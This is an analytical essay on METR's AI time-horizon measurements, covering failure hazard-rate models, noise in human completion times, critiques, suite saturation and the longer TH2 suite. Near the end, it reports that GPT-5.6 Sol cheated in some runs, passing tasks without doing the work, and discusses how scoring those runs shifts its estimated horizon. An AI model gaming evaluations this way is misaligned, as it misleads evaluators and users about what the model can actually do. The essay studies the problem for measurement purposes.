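Another way to estimate the horizon at high success levels is to model how attempts fail. Toby Ord of Oxford University suggested that an AI model has the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. A longer task has more steps, and a mistake in any of them can end the attempt. Statisticians call the chance of failing at each moment, given success up to then, the hazard rate.

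With a constant hazard rate, the success rate for a task of human time t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compares h to the half-life of a radioactive substance. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an AI model with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

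The half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord judged the half-life curve to fit the data about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two, but had not tested this formally.

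People's success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mix people of different ability.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concludes that an AI model's risk of failure falls as it gets further into a task. In a Weibull curve, the hazard rate falls over the task if the exponent k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model. Ord puts them mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans.

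### Why the curve can't show how failures happen

Differences between tasks can make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one. Suppose that, for some AI model, half the tasks at every length have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, with a constant hazard rate within each task.

| Human time | Average success | Prediction from one constant rate |
|---|---|---|
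| 1 hour | 73% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 58% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 45% | 28% |
| 8 hours | 36% | 8% |

Average success falls much more slowly than a single constant rate would predict, because the AI model still does well on the second kind of task even when it almost always fails the first. An analyst who saw only the averages might conclude that the AI model becomes more reliable as it works. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

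Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that any curve of METR's form with a slope β of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. The same is true of any Weibull curve with k of 1 or less, so Hamilton's estimates don't show that the hazard rate falls within a task.

Zhao then allowed the hazard rate to change within tasks as well. Each task has its own multiplier on the rate, and the multipliers have the same distribution at every task length. A METR curve with slope β can then come from any within-task exponent k of at least β. With a slope of 0.87, for example, the rate could be falling slightly (k = 0.9), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and no amount of extra data on the curve would distinguish them. Only a slope above 1 would settle the direction, because k would then also have to be above 1, meaning that the rate rises.

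### What repeated runs can add

Running the same AI model twice at each task provides the missing information, provided that the runs are independent once the task is given. If a task's multiplier is Z, the chance that one run succeeds is

p = e^(−Z t^k)

and the chance that two runs both succeed is

p² = e^(−2Z t^k) = e^(−Z (2^(1/k) t)^k)

The second expression is the chance that a single run succeeds at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard rate is constant, doing a task twice is exactly as risky as doing one task twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, the double-length task is riskier than the two runs, so the equivalent length is less than double. If the rate falls, the equivalent length is more than double.

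Zhao applied this to METR's records of individual runs. In the main analyses, no 95% interval showed a falling rate, and many showed a rising one. The table counts the AI models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes whose interval for k lies entirely above 1.

| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
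| All pairs, only tasks with timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row is a check against faults that affect a whole batch of runs, since these make runs at the same task agree more often, which looks like a rising rate. The third row casts the most doubt on the result, because the evidence for a rising rate disappears in TH1.1 when Zhao leaves out tasks with estimated human times.

Even a solid finding that k is above 1 would have two possible explanations. Mistakes may accumulate during a task, or longer tasks may be of a kind whose difficulty grows faster than the time humans need to complete them. To read k as a change within a task, an analyst has to assume that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a four-hour one. Analysts can't test this with METR's data, because each task has only one length. To test it, Zhao suggests running AI models repeatedly on shorter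 and longer versions of the same task.

### Succeeding once or every time

AI models with the same 80% success rate can behave very differently. One might always solve eight of ten tasks and never solve the other two, while another might have an independent 80% chance of solving each task on every run.

| | Always solves eight of ten | 80% chance on every run |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
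| At least one of four runs succeeds | 80% | 99.8% |
| All four runs succeed | 80% | 41% |

METR's 80% horizon uses only average success rates, so it can't distinguish an AI model that always completes 80% of tasks of a given length and always fails the rest from one that has an 80% chance of completing each task. A user who can check the results would prefer the second model and run it several times. A user who needs the same task done correctly every day would prefer the first, after finding out which tasks it can do.

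A Princeton reliability study found that AI agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Every model it covered had a substantial gap between the share of tasks it solved at least once and the share it solved every time.

Merlet Echavarría measured consistency as a time horizon in an October 2026 preprint on METR's data. According to Zhao, the task length, in human working time, at which an AI model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon.

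That gap is smaller than METR's curve alone would suggest, because repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the runs were independent, a model would need an 84% success rate on single runs to have a 50% chance of four successes in a row. At METR's average slope, the 84% horizon is about one-seventh of the 50% horizon.

### Horizons at 95% and 99%

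Curves that look similar near 50% success diverge at higher success levels. The table gives the horizons of a hypothetical AI model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The METR curve uses the average slope of 0.87, and the Weibull curve uses an exponent of 0.6, the value Ord reports for most AI models.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 hours 13 minutes | 44 minutes | 9 minutes |
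| METR's curve | 2 hours 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Weibull curve | 1 hour 31 minutes | 8 minutes | 31 seconds |

The longest 80% horizon is about twice the shortest, but the longest 99% horizon is 17 times the shortest. In a comparison by Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR's curve fits the data only slightly better, so the data don't show which is right. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. Zhao's proof weakens that kind of argument, because constant hazard rates within tasks could produce either curve.

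Estimates of the horizon at high success rates depend as much on the fitted curve's slope as on its shape. METR's published fit for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of 19 seconds, while the shared-slope fit implies about two minutes, even though its 50% horizon is shorter.

Occasional failures on trivial tasks make high-success horizons even harder to estimate. If an AI model fails one task in 200 however short the tasks are, its 99% horizon at METR's average slope is less than half as long as it would be without those failures. If it fails more than one in 100, it has no 99% horizon, because it doesn't reach 99% success even on the shortest tasks.

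Only direct measurement can settle these differences. Kwa says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of human completion times. A binomial calculation gives a similar number. An AI model with a true success rate of 99% would have about a 5% chance of completing 300 unrelated tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score on fewer tasks couldn't show with 95% confidence that its success rate was above 99%. For a 95% success rate, the same calculation gives about 60 tasks.

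If each band covered one doubling of human time, the range from one second to 30 hours would need about 17 bands, and a 99% horizon would need roughly 5,000 tasks, compared with the 228 in TH1.1. Adding variants of existing tasks wouldn't be enough, because Kwa requires diverse tasks to catch the unusual kinds that would cause an AI model to fail in real use.

The scoring would also have to be almost error-free. If 2% of the tasks were broken or had wrong answers, even a perfect AI model would score only 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every AI model. Kwa therefore says the share of faulty tasks must be far below 1%.

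## How much error comes from the human completion times?

The human time for a single task can easily be off by a factor of two or three. Many of these errors cancel out across a suite of 228 tasks, but less so among the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest AI models. Correcting for these errors might lower those models' 50% horizons by about 30%. The choice of whom to time can matter far more, because someone who knows the code may finish many times faster than a newcomer.

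### How a task gets its human time

HCAST supplies nearly all the tasks longer than a minute. Its human completion times come from baseliners, who are outside contractors in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Kwa and colleagues, they average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They work in the same computing environment as the AI models, and METR records their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They receive bonuses for completing a task and for finishing faster than other baseliners.

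METR timed the other two collections differently. Its own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that times only reading the question and choosing an answer. The usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, far too much for a two-second task. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so all its tasks have the same human time. These baseliners could use AI tools, which may have made the threshold for success too high.

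A task typically has about four human attempts, as Nguyen and Fithian note, but METR uses only the successful ones. In the original study, it kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460 at HCAST tasks. METR excluded failed attempts partly because measuring how people's success rate on each task rises with time would take many more attempts, and partly because people often failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as boredom or an interruption. The pay scheme added to these failures, because a person who expected to fail could earn more by giving up early and starting another task.

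METR takes the geometric mean of the human completion times from successful attempts because times for the same task are spread roughly symmetrically on a logarithmic scale. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI models' success better than the ordinary average.

If nobody succeeded at a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates the human time, sometimes with an expert's help. Informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks can guide the estimate. In TH1.1, 29% of the human times are estimates, compared with 12% in the original study. Among the times of eight hours or more, 26 of 31 are estimates, compared with only about a fifth of the shorter times. The other five long times may well belong to the five RE-Bench tasks, whose eight hours is a limit that METR set. If so, METR has no measured completion time for any task that long.

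Money is the main obstacle to better data on human completion times. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors said that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on timing people.

### How noisy are the times?

In a March 2026 post for METR, Barry measured the noise in the human completion times. For baselines, he compared the times of different people who completed the same task. For estimates, he compared each estimate with a successful baseline recorded later for the same task. He treated each time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

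| Source of the human time | Standard deviation of its logarithm | 80% fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One successful baseline | 0.78 | about 3 |
| Two successful baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four successful baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| Estimate | 1.05 | about 4 |

The rows for two and four baselines follow from Barry's figure for one, because the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of people. For a task whose true length is eight hours, 80% of estimates would fall between about 2 and 32 hours.

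Estimates may be even noisier than this. In a reply to Moss's post, Barry recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates were within a factor of three of the baseliners' times, whereas a standard deviation of 1.05 implies 70%. Noise in the baselines could explain some of the difference. But the comparison is possible only for tasks that a baseliner completed. METR relies on estimates for tasks that nobody completed, and those may be harder to judge.

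The log-normal distribution is also only an approximation. Korenblit, a data science student, reanalysed METR's individual timings and found more extreme values than this distribution predicts, especially very slow attempts.

### Why the longest tasks are probably overestimates

A task can rank among the longest because it takes people a long time or because its human completion time was overestimated. Random errors therefore make the longest estimates too high on average, even if estimates overall are equally likely to be too high or too low.

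In this invented example, a suite has three tasks at each doubling of true length, from about a minute to 16 hours. At each length, the three listed times are half the true length, equal to it and double it. The AI model has a true 50% horizon of 16 hours, and its odds of success halve with each doubling of true length.

| Listed time | True lengths of these tasks | Success rate if the list were right | Observed success rate |
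|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2, 4 and 8 hours | 80% | 79% |
| 8 hours | 4, 8 and 16 hours | 67% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 8 and 16 hours | 50% | 58% |
| 32 hours | 16 hours | 33% | 50% |

Overestimates and underestimates of completion time nearly balance in the middle of the range. They don't balance at 16 hours, because the suite has no 32-hour task that could have been listed at 16 hours. As a result, the AI model appears to do better on long tasks than it does, and its observed success rate doesn't fall to 50% until 32 hours. A curve of METR's form fitted to the whole suite crosses 50% a little above 20 hours instead of at 16.

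An AI model with a one-hour horizon would hardly benefit, because the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of its horizon.

The same errors slightly lower the 80% horizon. Among the tasks listed at four hours, the task that really takes eight hours lowers the success rate by more than the task that really takes two hours raises it. The observed success rate at four hours is therefore just under 80%, which puts the estimated 80% horizon slightly below four hours.

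### Extrapolating back to noiseless times

Nobody can remove the errors from METR's list, but Barry could add more and see what happened. The method is called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". He applied it as follows:

1. Take the noise level of each human time from the measurements above. SWAA tasks count as exact.
2. Multiply each human time by a random factor whose variance on the logarithmic scale is λ times that of the existing noise. With λ = 1, the total noise variance doubles.
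3. Fit the success curve again, and repeat for 200 noisy datasets at each value of λ.
4. Fit the equation (horizon with added noise)/(original horizon) = e^(gλ), where g measures how fast the horizon grows with noise.
5. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original one times e^(−g).

For Claude Opus 4.6 and METR's own curve, the correction is −36%, so g is about 0.45. Doubling the noise variance would therefore raise the horizon by about 57% on average. The method assumes that removing the existing noise would lower the horizon by the same amount on a logarithmic scale. The table gives Barry's results for this AI model with several of the curves from his earlier comparison.

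| Curve | 50% horizon before | 50% horizon corrected | 80% horizon corrected | 50% horizon corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 12 hours | 7 h 38 min (−36%) | 1 h 16 min (+9%) | 5 h 20 min |
| Reliability ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7 h 4 min (−37%) | 1 h 25 min (+11%) | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull curve | 11.2 hours | 6 h 49 min (−39%) | 1 h 14 min (+9%) | 5 h 13 min |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7 h 51 min (−6%) | 1 h 30 min (−6%) | 5 h 36 min |
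| Local regression | — | no result | 1 h 23 min (+23%) | no result |

Before the correction, the longest 50% horizon is 43% above the shortest, and afterwards it is 15% above. The horizon estimated with a shared slope changes least, probably because noise raises the horizon largely by flattening an AI model's own curve, and a shared slope limits that flattening. This is another reason to prefer a horizon of around eight hours to the published 12.

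Removing the public tasks as well lowers all four corrected horizons to between five and six hours, just above the lower end of METR's published interval. Two defensible changes can together move the estimate across nearly the whole lower half of that interval.

Barry warns against relying on the exact figures. With λ = 1, the central 95% of the noisy datasets ranged from no change in the 50% horizon to an increase of 150%. The method also extrapolates to a noise level that no dataset has, and it requires an accurate starting value for the noise. If the standard deviation for estimates were 1.3, as the recollected 60% implies, and estimated tasks caused nearly all of the effect, the correction would be about −50% instead of −36%.

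For leading AI models, he estimates that the 50% horizon should fall by about 30%, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible. The 80% horizon should perhaps rise by 20%, with a possible range of 0 to 50%. For AI models before Claude Opus 4.5, the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

### Capping the listed times at eight hours

In a much simpler test, Barry also lowered every human completion time above eight hours to exactly eight. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, while the 50% horizons of older models and the 80% horizons changed less. A fall of that size would put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon between 10 and 11 hours.

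Some models' horizons stayed above eight hours even though no task was listed as taking longer than that. Barry concludes that a few wildly exaggerated human times did not cause the long horizons. However, the horizons above eight hours then come entirely from extending the curve beyond the longest listed task.

The cap can correct too little, since it doesn't correct a two-hour task listed at six hours, or too much, since it shortens tasks that really take 30 hours. SIMEX covers errors at every length but depends on an uncertain extrapolation. Both tests suggest that the 50% horizon is lower, but they only narrow the reduction to roughly 10 to 40%.

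### Can the long tasks also be underestimates?

Kwa and colleagues expected the opposite error, with listed times that are too short, because METR counts only successful attempts. Suppose four people would need 4, 6, 10 and 16 hours for a task, but only the first two finish because METR paid for at most eight hours. The listed time would be the geometric mean of those two times, 4.9 hours, which is 38% shorter than the 7.9 hours for all four.

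This bias is greatest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeed. It also depends on why people fail. If they give up from boredom, their failures are weak evidence of the task's length. If they fail because the task requires a lucky guess, AI models face the same obstacle, and the task is harder than its listed time suggests.

The two arguments can both be right because they concern different errors. Random noise makes the longest times in any list too high, while counting only successes makes measured times too low. Noise probably matters more for the longest tasks in TH1.1, because nearly all their human times are estimates. But researchers base some of those estimates on successful baselines for similar tasks, so they can also be too low. The data don't show which error is larger.

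### What other conventions would do

Lengthening every human time by the same factor would not change the ratios between AI models' time horizons, but most realistic changes to METR's conventions would affect some tasks more than others.

| Change | Effect on human times | Effect across AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean instead of geometric | about 25% longer on average | smaller where most times are estimates, so the strongest models gain less |
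| Failed attempts count as lower bounds | longer, mostly on hard tasks | the strongest models gain most |
| More skilled baseliners | shorter | equal only if they are faster by the same factor at every length |
| People who know the codebase | up to 18 times shorter in one small test | probably unequal |

The 25% figure comes from Kwa's January 2026 post for METR. If one person took one hour on a task and another took four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the arithmetic mean is 2.5, which happens to be 25% higher. A task with only one successful baseline, or with an estimated time, would have the same time under either mean.

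METR could count failed attempts as lower bounds on completion time by using survival analysis, which comes from medicine and handles patients who are still alive when a study ends. An attempt that failed after five hours would then be evidence that the task takes more than five hours. Kwa says METR rejected this because baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons.

Baseliners of different skill could produce shorter or longer completion times. Kwa thinks top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, while the original paper describes the baseliners as much more skilled than the average software engineer. Given the spread Barry measured, the slower of two successful baseliners typically takes 2.4 times as long as the faster. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the fastest baseline for each task, then only the slowest, and report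 that their results were largely robust.

### Newcomers and people who know the code

Kwa and colleagues tested how familiarity with the code affects completion times, using real jobs from METR's own software. The code's maintainers made three repairs in five minutes each, while outside baseliners needed 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth repair took a maintainer 20 minutes and a baseliner 113, and the baseliner's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. Overall, the maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster.

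AI models succeeded on these jobs about as often as the baseliners' times predicted, and much less often than the maintainers' times predicted. Three AI models failed in all 30 runs of one five-minute job, which was to add simple comments to ten files. So for work that depends on knowledge of a project, a newcomer's time better predicts whether an AI model will succeed. But a maintainer who reads "two hours" as two hours of their own work will expect too much, because at these ratios the same work would take them 7 to 24 minutes.

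METR designs its suite to need little prior knowledge, so the gap should be smaller there, but it doesn't disappear. METR's staff watched 50 recordings and found that baseliners spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer took 25 to 75% of the time.

A second small test suggests that familiarity matters most on short tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, estimates how long each repair would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. METR timed its baseliners on six of these repairs. Four were listed at under 15 minutes, which METR had converted to 3.9 minutes, but they took an average of 33 minutes. The other two were listed at one to four hours, which METR had converted to 120 minutes, and they took an average of 132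 minutes.

Using the benchmark's own times, Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds, compared with 6.4 minutes on METR's suite. o1, a stronger model, had a horizon of 51 minutes, compared with 39 minutes on METR's suite. The tasks differ as well as the times, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, but it shows that a new set of human times could change some models' horizons much more than others'.

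### Witkin's critique and the replies

The harshest criticism of the human times comes from Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026). He calls the baselines "awful" and argues that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from METR's chart.

Witkin first objects that the baseliners were far too small and biased a group to represent software engineers, let alone "humans". METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original study had only about three successful completion times per HCAST task, many of them from the same people.

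He also objects to how baseliners were paid. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked more slowly. Those who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time on the task, and the fastest person got a further bonus of the full rate times that average. At $100 an hour and an average of four hours, the speed bonus would be $400. Finishing an hour sooner would cost $100 in wages, so hurrying would increase expected earnings only if it raised the chance of winning the speed bonus by more than 25 percentage points.

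That calculation assumes that a baseliner who finishes an hour early isn't paid for that hour. A baseliner with another task waiting loses no pay by finishing early, and Kwa and colleagues describe contractors who gave up early for this reason. Hourly pay may have lengthened the times, but no experiment shows by how much.

Witkin's best evidence that the times are too long is METR's own comparison of baseliners with its maintainers. He argues that if a task takes a baseliner five hours and a specialist one hour, calling it a five-hour task exaggerates how much skilled work an AI model can replace. This is a fair objection to how people quote the figures but a weaker one to the measurement, because METR says it times people without prior knowledge of the project, and their times predicted the AI models' success better than the maintainers' times did.

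Defenders of the chart commonly reply that inflated human times would change its scale but not the rate of growth. Witkin answers that the errors are unlikely to be uniform. He suspects that using specialists would reduce the times for long tasks much more than for short ones, which would make progress look slower. The two small tests of familiarity found the opposite pattern, with the largest time savings on the shortest tasks. They don't refute him, because they cover only ten tasks between them and familiarity with a project isn't the same as expertise in a subject.

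Witkin is right that METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in human times. He also says that proper intervals are impossible, because the sample is biased and the same people did several tasks. Standard methods, such as resampling people instead of attempts, can account for people doing several tasks, but no interval can correct for people whom METR never recruited. Witkin expects the missing uncertainty to be "enormous", and it is large for a single task, but including it widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

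METR did not comment before Transformer published Witkin's essay. In the discussion there, a reader argued that the chart clearly contains some information and urged Witkin to predict how long a different group of people, paid differently, would take. Witkin replied that the chart is too noisy to justify any change of view, beyond accepting that AI is improving at software engineering. He said he would consider making such predictions.

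METR or a critic could carry out the reader's proposal by paying a random sample of specialists a fixed fee to do a few dozen of the same tasks, then comparing their times with the original ones. If the ratio of new to original times were the same at every task length, the comparisons between AI models would still hold, and only the time horizons in hours would need to change.

### Why independent noise doesn't settle the matter

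In METR's original paper, Kwa and colleagues tested how errors in the human times affect the predicted date when AI models reach a one-month horizon. They multiplied every task's time by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baselines, recalculated the date, and repeated this 10,000 times. The added noise had little effect on the date.

The test concerned the trend across many AI models, not any single model's horizon. At the time, the best AI model had a horizon of under two hours, and the suite had many longer tasks to constrain its fitted curve. The suite has few tasks longer than Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, and in Barry's analysis the same kind of noise inflates that horizon considerably.

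The test also assumed that each task's error was independent of the others. Independent errors partly cancel when many tasks are averaged. With Barry's standard deviation of 1.05, the average of 26 independent estimates would typically be wrong by about 23%. But if the researchers who made those 26 estimates all tended to estimate double the true time, the average would be wrong by a factor of two, however many tasks METR added.

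In his January 2026 post for METR, Kwa argues that even errors that depend on task length would hardly affect the doubling time, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. But he also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so a shared error in their estimated times could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025. Timing people on these tasks could reveal such an error, which adding random noise to the task times can't do. METR will also need to time people on the tasks in TH2, which are longer still.

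## What happens when an AI model can do nearly all the tasks?

METR locates a time horizon between shorter tasks that the AI model mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. When a model also completes many of the longest tasks in the suite, there are too few failures to set an upper limit on the estimate. Evaluators call this saturation. The results then show that the model is better than earlier ones, but not how much better, as Lee wrote of Claude Opus 4.6.

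METR released TH1.1 on 29 January 2026. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR already described the suite as nearly saturated and said that measuring stronger AI models would require longer tasks.

### Why the estimate becomes unstable

A task adds most to the precision of the horizon estimate when its outcome is hard to predict. Its contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the AI model's chance of success, so a task with a 99% chance of success contributes only about a twenty-fifth as much as one with a 50% chance. When an AI model can do nearly all the tasks in the suite, most of them contribute almost nothing.

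It is hard to estimate the horizon and the slope separately from the tasks that still matter. A curve with a horizon of 20 hours and a slope β of 0.9 predicts nearly the same success rates as one with a horizon of 40 hours and a slope of 0.7. The predictions differ by less than three percentage points on tasks of up to four hours, by 6 points at 8 hours and by about 10 at 16 hours. TH1.1 has 26 tasks of 8 to 16 hours. If an AI model's runs at the same task always have the same result, the success rate on those 26 tasks has a standard error of about 9 points. The data would therefore hardly distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

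The table gives a rough calculation of how the error grows. It assumes that the tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale up to 30 hours, that the true slope is 0.87, and that the fit estimates both the horizon and the slope. The number of tasks is set so that the 95% confidence interval for an AI model with a one-hour horizon extends a factor of two in each direction.

| True 50% horizon | 95% interval for the 50% horizon | 95% interval for the 80% horizon |
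|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | factor of 2.0 each way | factor of 2.4 each way |
| 4 hours | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 16 hours | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 30 hours | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 60 hours | 8.9 | 3.4 |
| 120 hours | 29 | 6.5 |

The formula behind the table assumes symmetric errors, but real intervals extend further upwards. It also assumes that METR's curve is correct, but the choice of curve already changed the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5.

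### The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its time-horizon page on 8 May 2026. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the TH1.1 suite take people at least 16 hours. On the same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

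Those five tasks can do little to narrow the range. If each took a person 20 hours, a curve of average slope would predict that an AI model with an 8.5-hour horizon solves about 1.6 of them and one with a 55-hour horizon about 3.5. Chance could easily produce a difference of two tasks. Most of the evidence on Mythos Preview therefore comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, and the curve extrapolates from those to longer tasks.

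Oddly, the interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Claude Opus 4.6, a weaker model. Its upper end is 6.5 times its lower end, compared with 13 times for Opus 4.6. The slopes of the fitted curves may explain this. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview is about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about 1. The slope for Opus 4.6 was about 0.6. Near the horizon, raising the success rate by ten percentage points would lengthen the estimate by about half for Mythos Preview, but would nearly double it for Opus 4.6. A steeper curve can therefore produce a narrower interval, even when the suite has fewer tasks that challenge the model.

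METR says "at least 16 hours" because it doesn't trust its task suite beyond that point. The figure is not a statistical lower bound, and the 95% confidence interval includes horizons as short as 8.5 hours. If the estimate is 16 hours and its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, METR could say with 95% confidence only that the horizon is at least about nine and a half hours.

### Is there room left at 80%?

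The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called this a red herring because METR's task suite is saturated only at the "arbitrary 50% success level". He argued that the existing tasks leave plenty of room to measure progress at 80% success and even more at 95%.

The table above supports him on the 80% horizon. The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% horizon for an AI model whose horizons fall in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, but more certain for one with a 50% horizon of 16 hours or more. The suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than an 80% horizon of four hours, including dozens that the AI model should fail fairly often.

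But this helps only temporarily. If the slope stays at 1, an AI model's 80% horizon will reach 16 hours when its 50% horizon reaches 64 hours, two doublings after Mythos Preview.

Headroom at a 95% success rate is harder to use because TH1.1 has too few tasks to measure a rate that high. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to reliable performance, but that doesn't help METR measure the 50% horizon itself, which was Wildeford's concern.

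### How the scoring of cheating decides the result

In June 2026 METR published three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had cheated in some of its runs. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the work the task was meant to require. The last column of the table is calculated from METR's curve at its average slope, but the actual fits may have had other slopes.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | Implied success on 16-hour tasks |
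|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 42% |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 79% |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | 92% or more |

Suppose that an AI model makes ten runs at 16-hour tasks. Four succeed honestly, one fails honestly and five involve cheating. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 4 out of 10, with six failures. The rate is 4 out of 5 if METR discards the cheating runs and 9 out of 10 if cheating counts as success, with one failure in either case.

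When a model can do nearly all the tasks in a suite, such a change in the scoring rule removes most of the evidence that limits the horizon from above. The horizons under the two scoring rules differ by a factor of at least 24. The choice of curve matters much less. METR's curve crosses 50% at 270 hours, and a Weibull curve with the same success rates at 8 and 30 hours would cross it at roughly 210 hours.

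Counting cheating as failure is the best candidate for the standard rule. The horizon is meant to describe work that an AI model can do in place of a person, and in these runs the model didn't do the work. The rule also fits METR's usual practice of rescoring such runs after review. But a run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task honestly. If it often could have, the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low.

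Discarding the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated treats them as missing data. This would be fair if cheating was unrelated to how hard the task was for the model. But if the model cheated mostly where it would otherwise have failed, discarding those runs removes failures and keeps successes, which makes the estimated time horizon too long. Discarding runs also leaves less data on the affected tasks.

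The argument for counting cheating as success is that the AI model met the condition the scoring program checked, which might matter to someone who wants to know what a model can achieve by any means. But METR's human times come from people who did the work, so they don't measure the difficulty of what a model did if it avoided the work. A horizon of 270 hours that counts cheating as success may reflect faults in the scoring more than skill at tasks that take people several weeks.

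If the reviewers caught every case of cheating, the first and last estimates bound what the horizon would have been had the AI model worked honestly. That horizon would be shortest if every cheating run would have failed without cheating, and longest if every one would have succeeded. Sampling error widens this range. If the reviewers missed some cases, even the shortest estimate could be too long.

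METR considered none of the three estimates robust, so they can't settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks above Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol would be behind at 11.3 hours and far ahead at 71 hours. More runs of the same kind would not help much, because the disagreement is about how to score them. Repairing the affected tasks and running the model again would give new evidence, unless the model found another way to cheat.

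### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR responded to saturation with TH2, which appeared with the report of 20 November 2026 by Kinniment and colleagues. The report covers public AI models' abilities in work relevant to AI research and development. According to its full title, these abilities are "improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure".

TH2's longer tasks allow it to measure longer horizons, which makes the estimate of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra easier to defend. A 40-hour horizon would be longer than any task in TH1.1, so METR could reach that estimate on TH1.1 only by extrapolating the curve.

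The table above shows roughly how long the new tasks need to be. If the number of tasks per doubling stays the same, the width of the interval depends on the ratio between the longest task and the horizon. METR could measure a four-hour horizon fairly well with TH1.1, which has tasks of up to 30 hours. To measure a 40-hour horizon equally well, it would need tasks of up to 300 hours, or seven and a half work weeks.

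Timing people on such tasks would be expensive. METR paid its earlier baseliners $50 to $100 an hour. At that rate, four attempts at a single 300-hour task would cost $60,000 to $120,000 before bonuses. People working for weeks are also more likely to give up or leave.

The practical alternative is to estimate the human times, as METR did for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, but any error the estimates share then shifts the horizons. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, about the same as the sampling error for a four-hour horizon in the table. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

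Because TH2 includes tasks beyond the AI model's reach, METR no longer has to guess where the curve would cross 50%. But the listed times of those tasks now matter more. If they are wrong, METR may locate the crossing precisely but get the wrong number of hours. TH2 still improves comparisons between AI models on the same suite, but a claim that an AI model can replace a week of human work requires accurate times.

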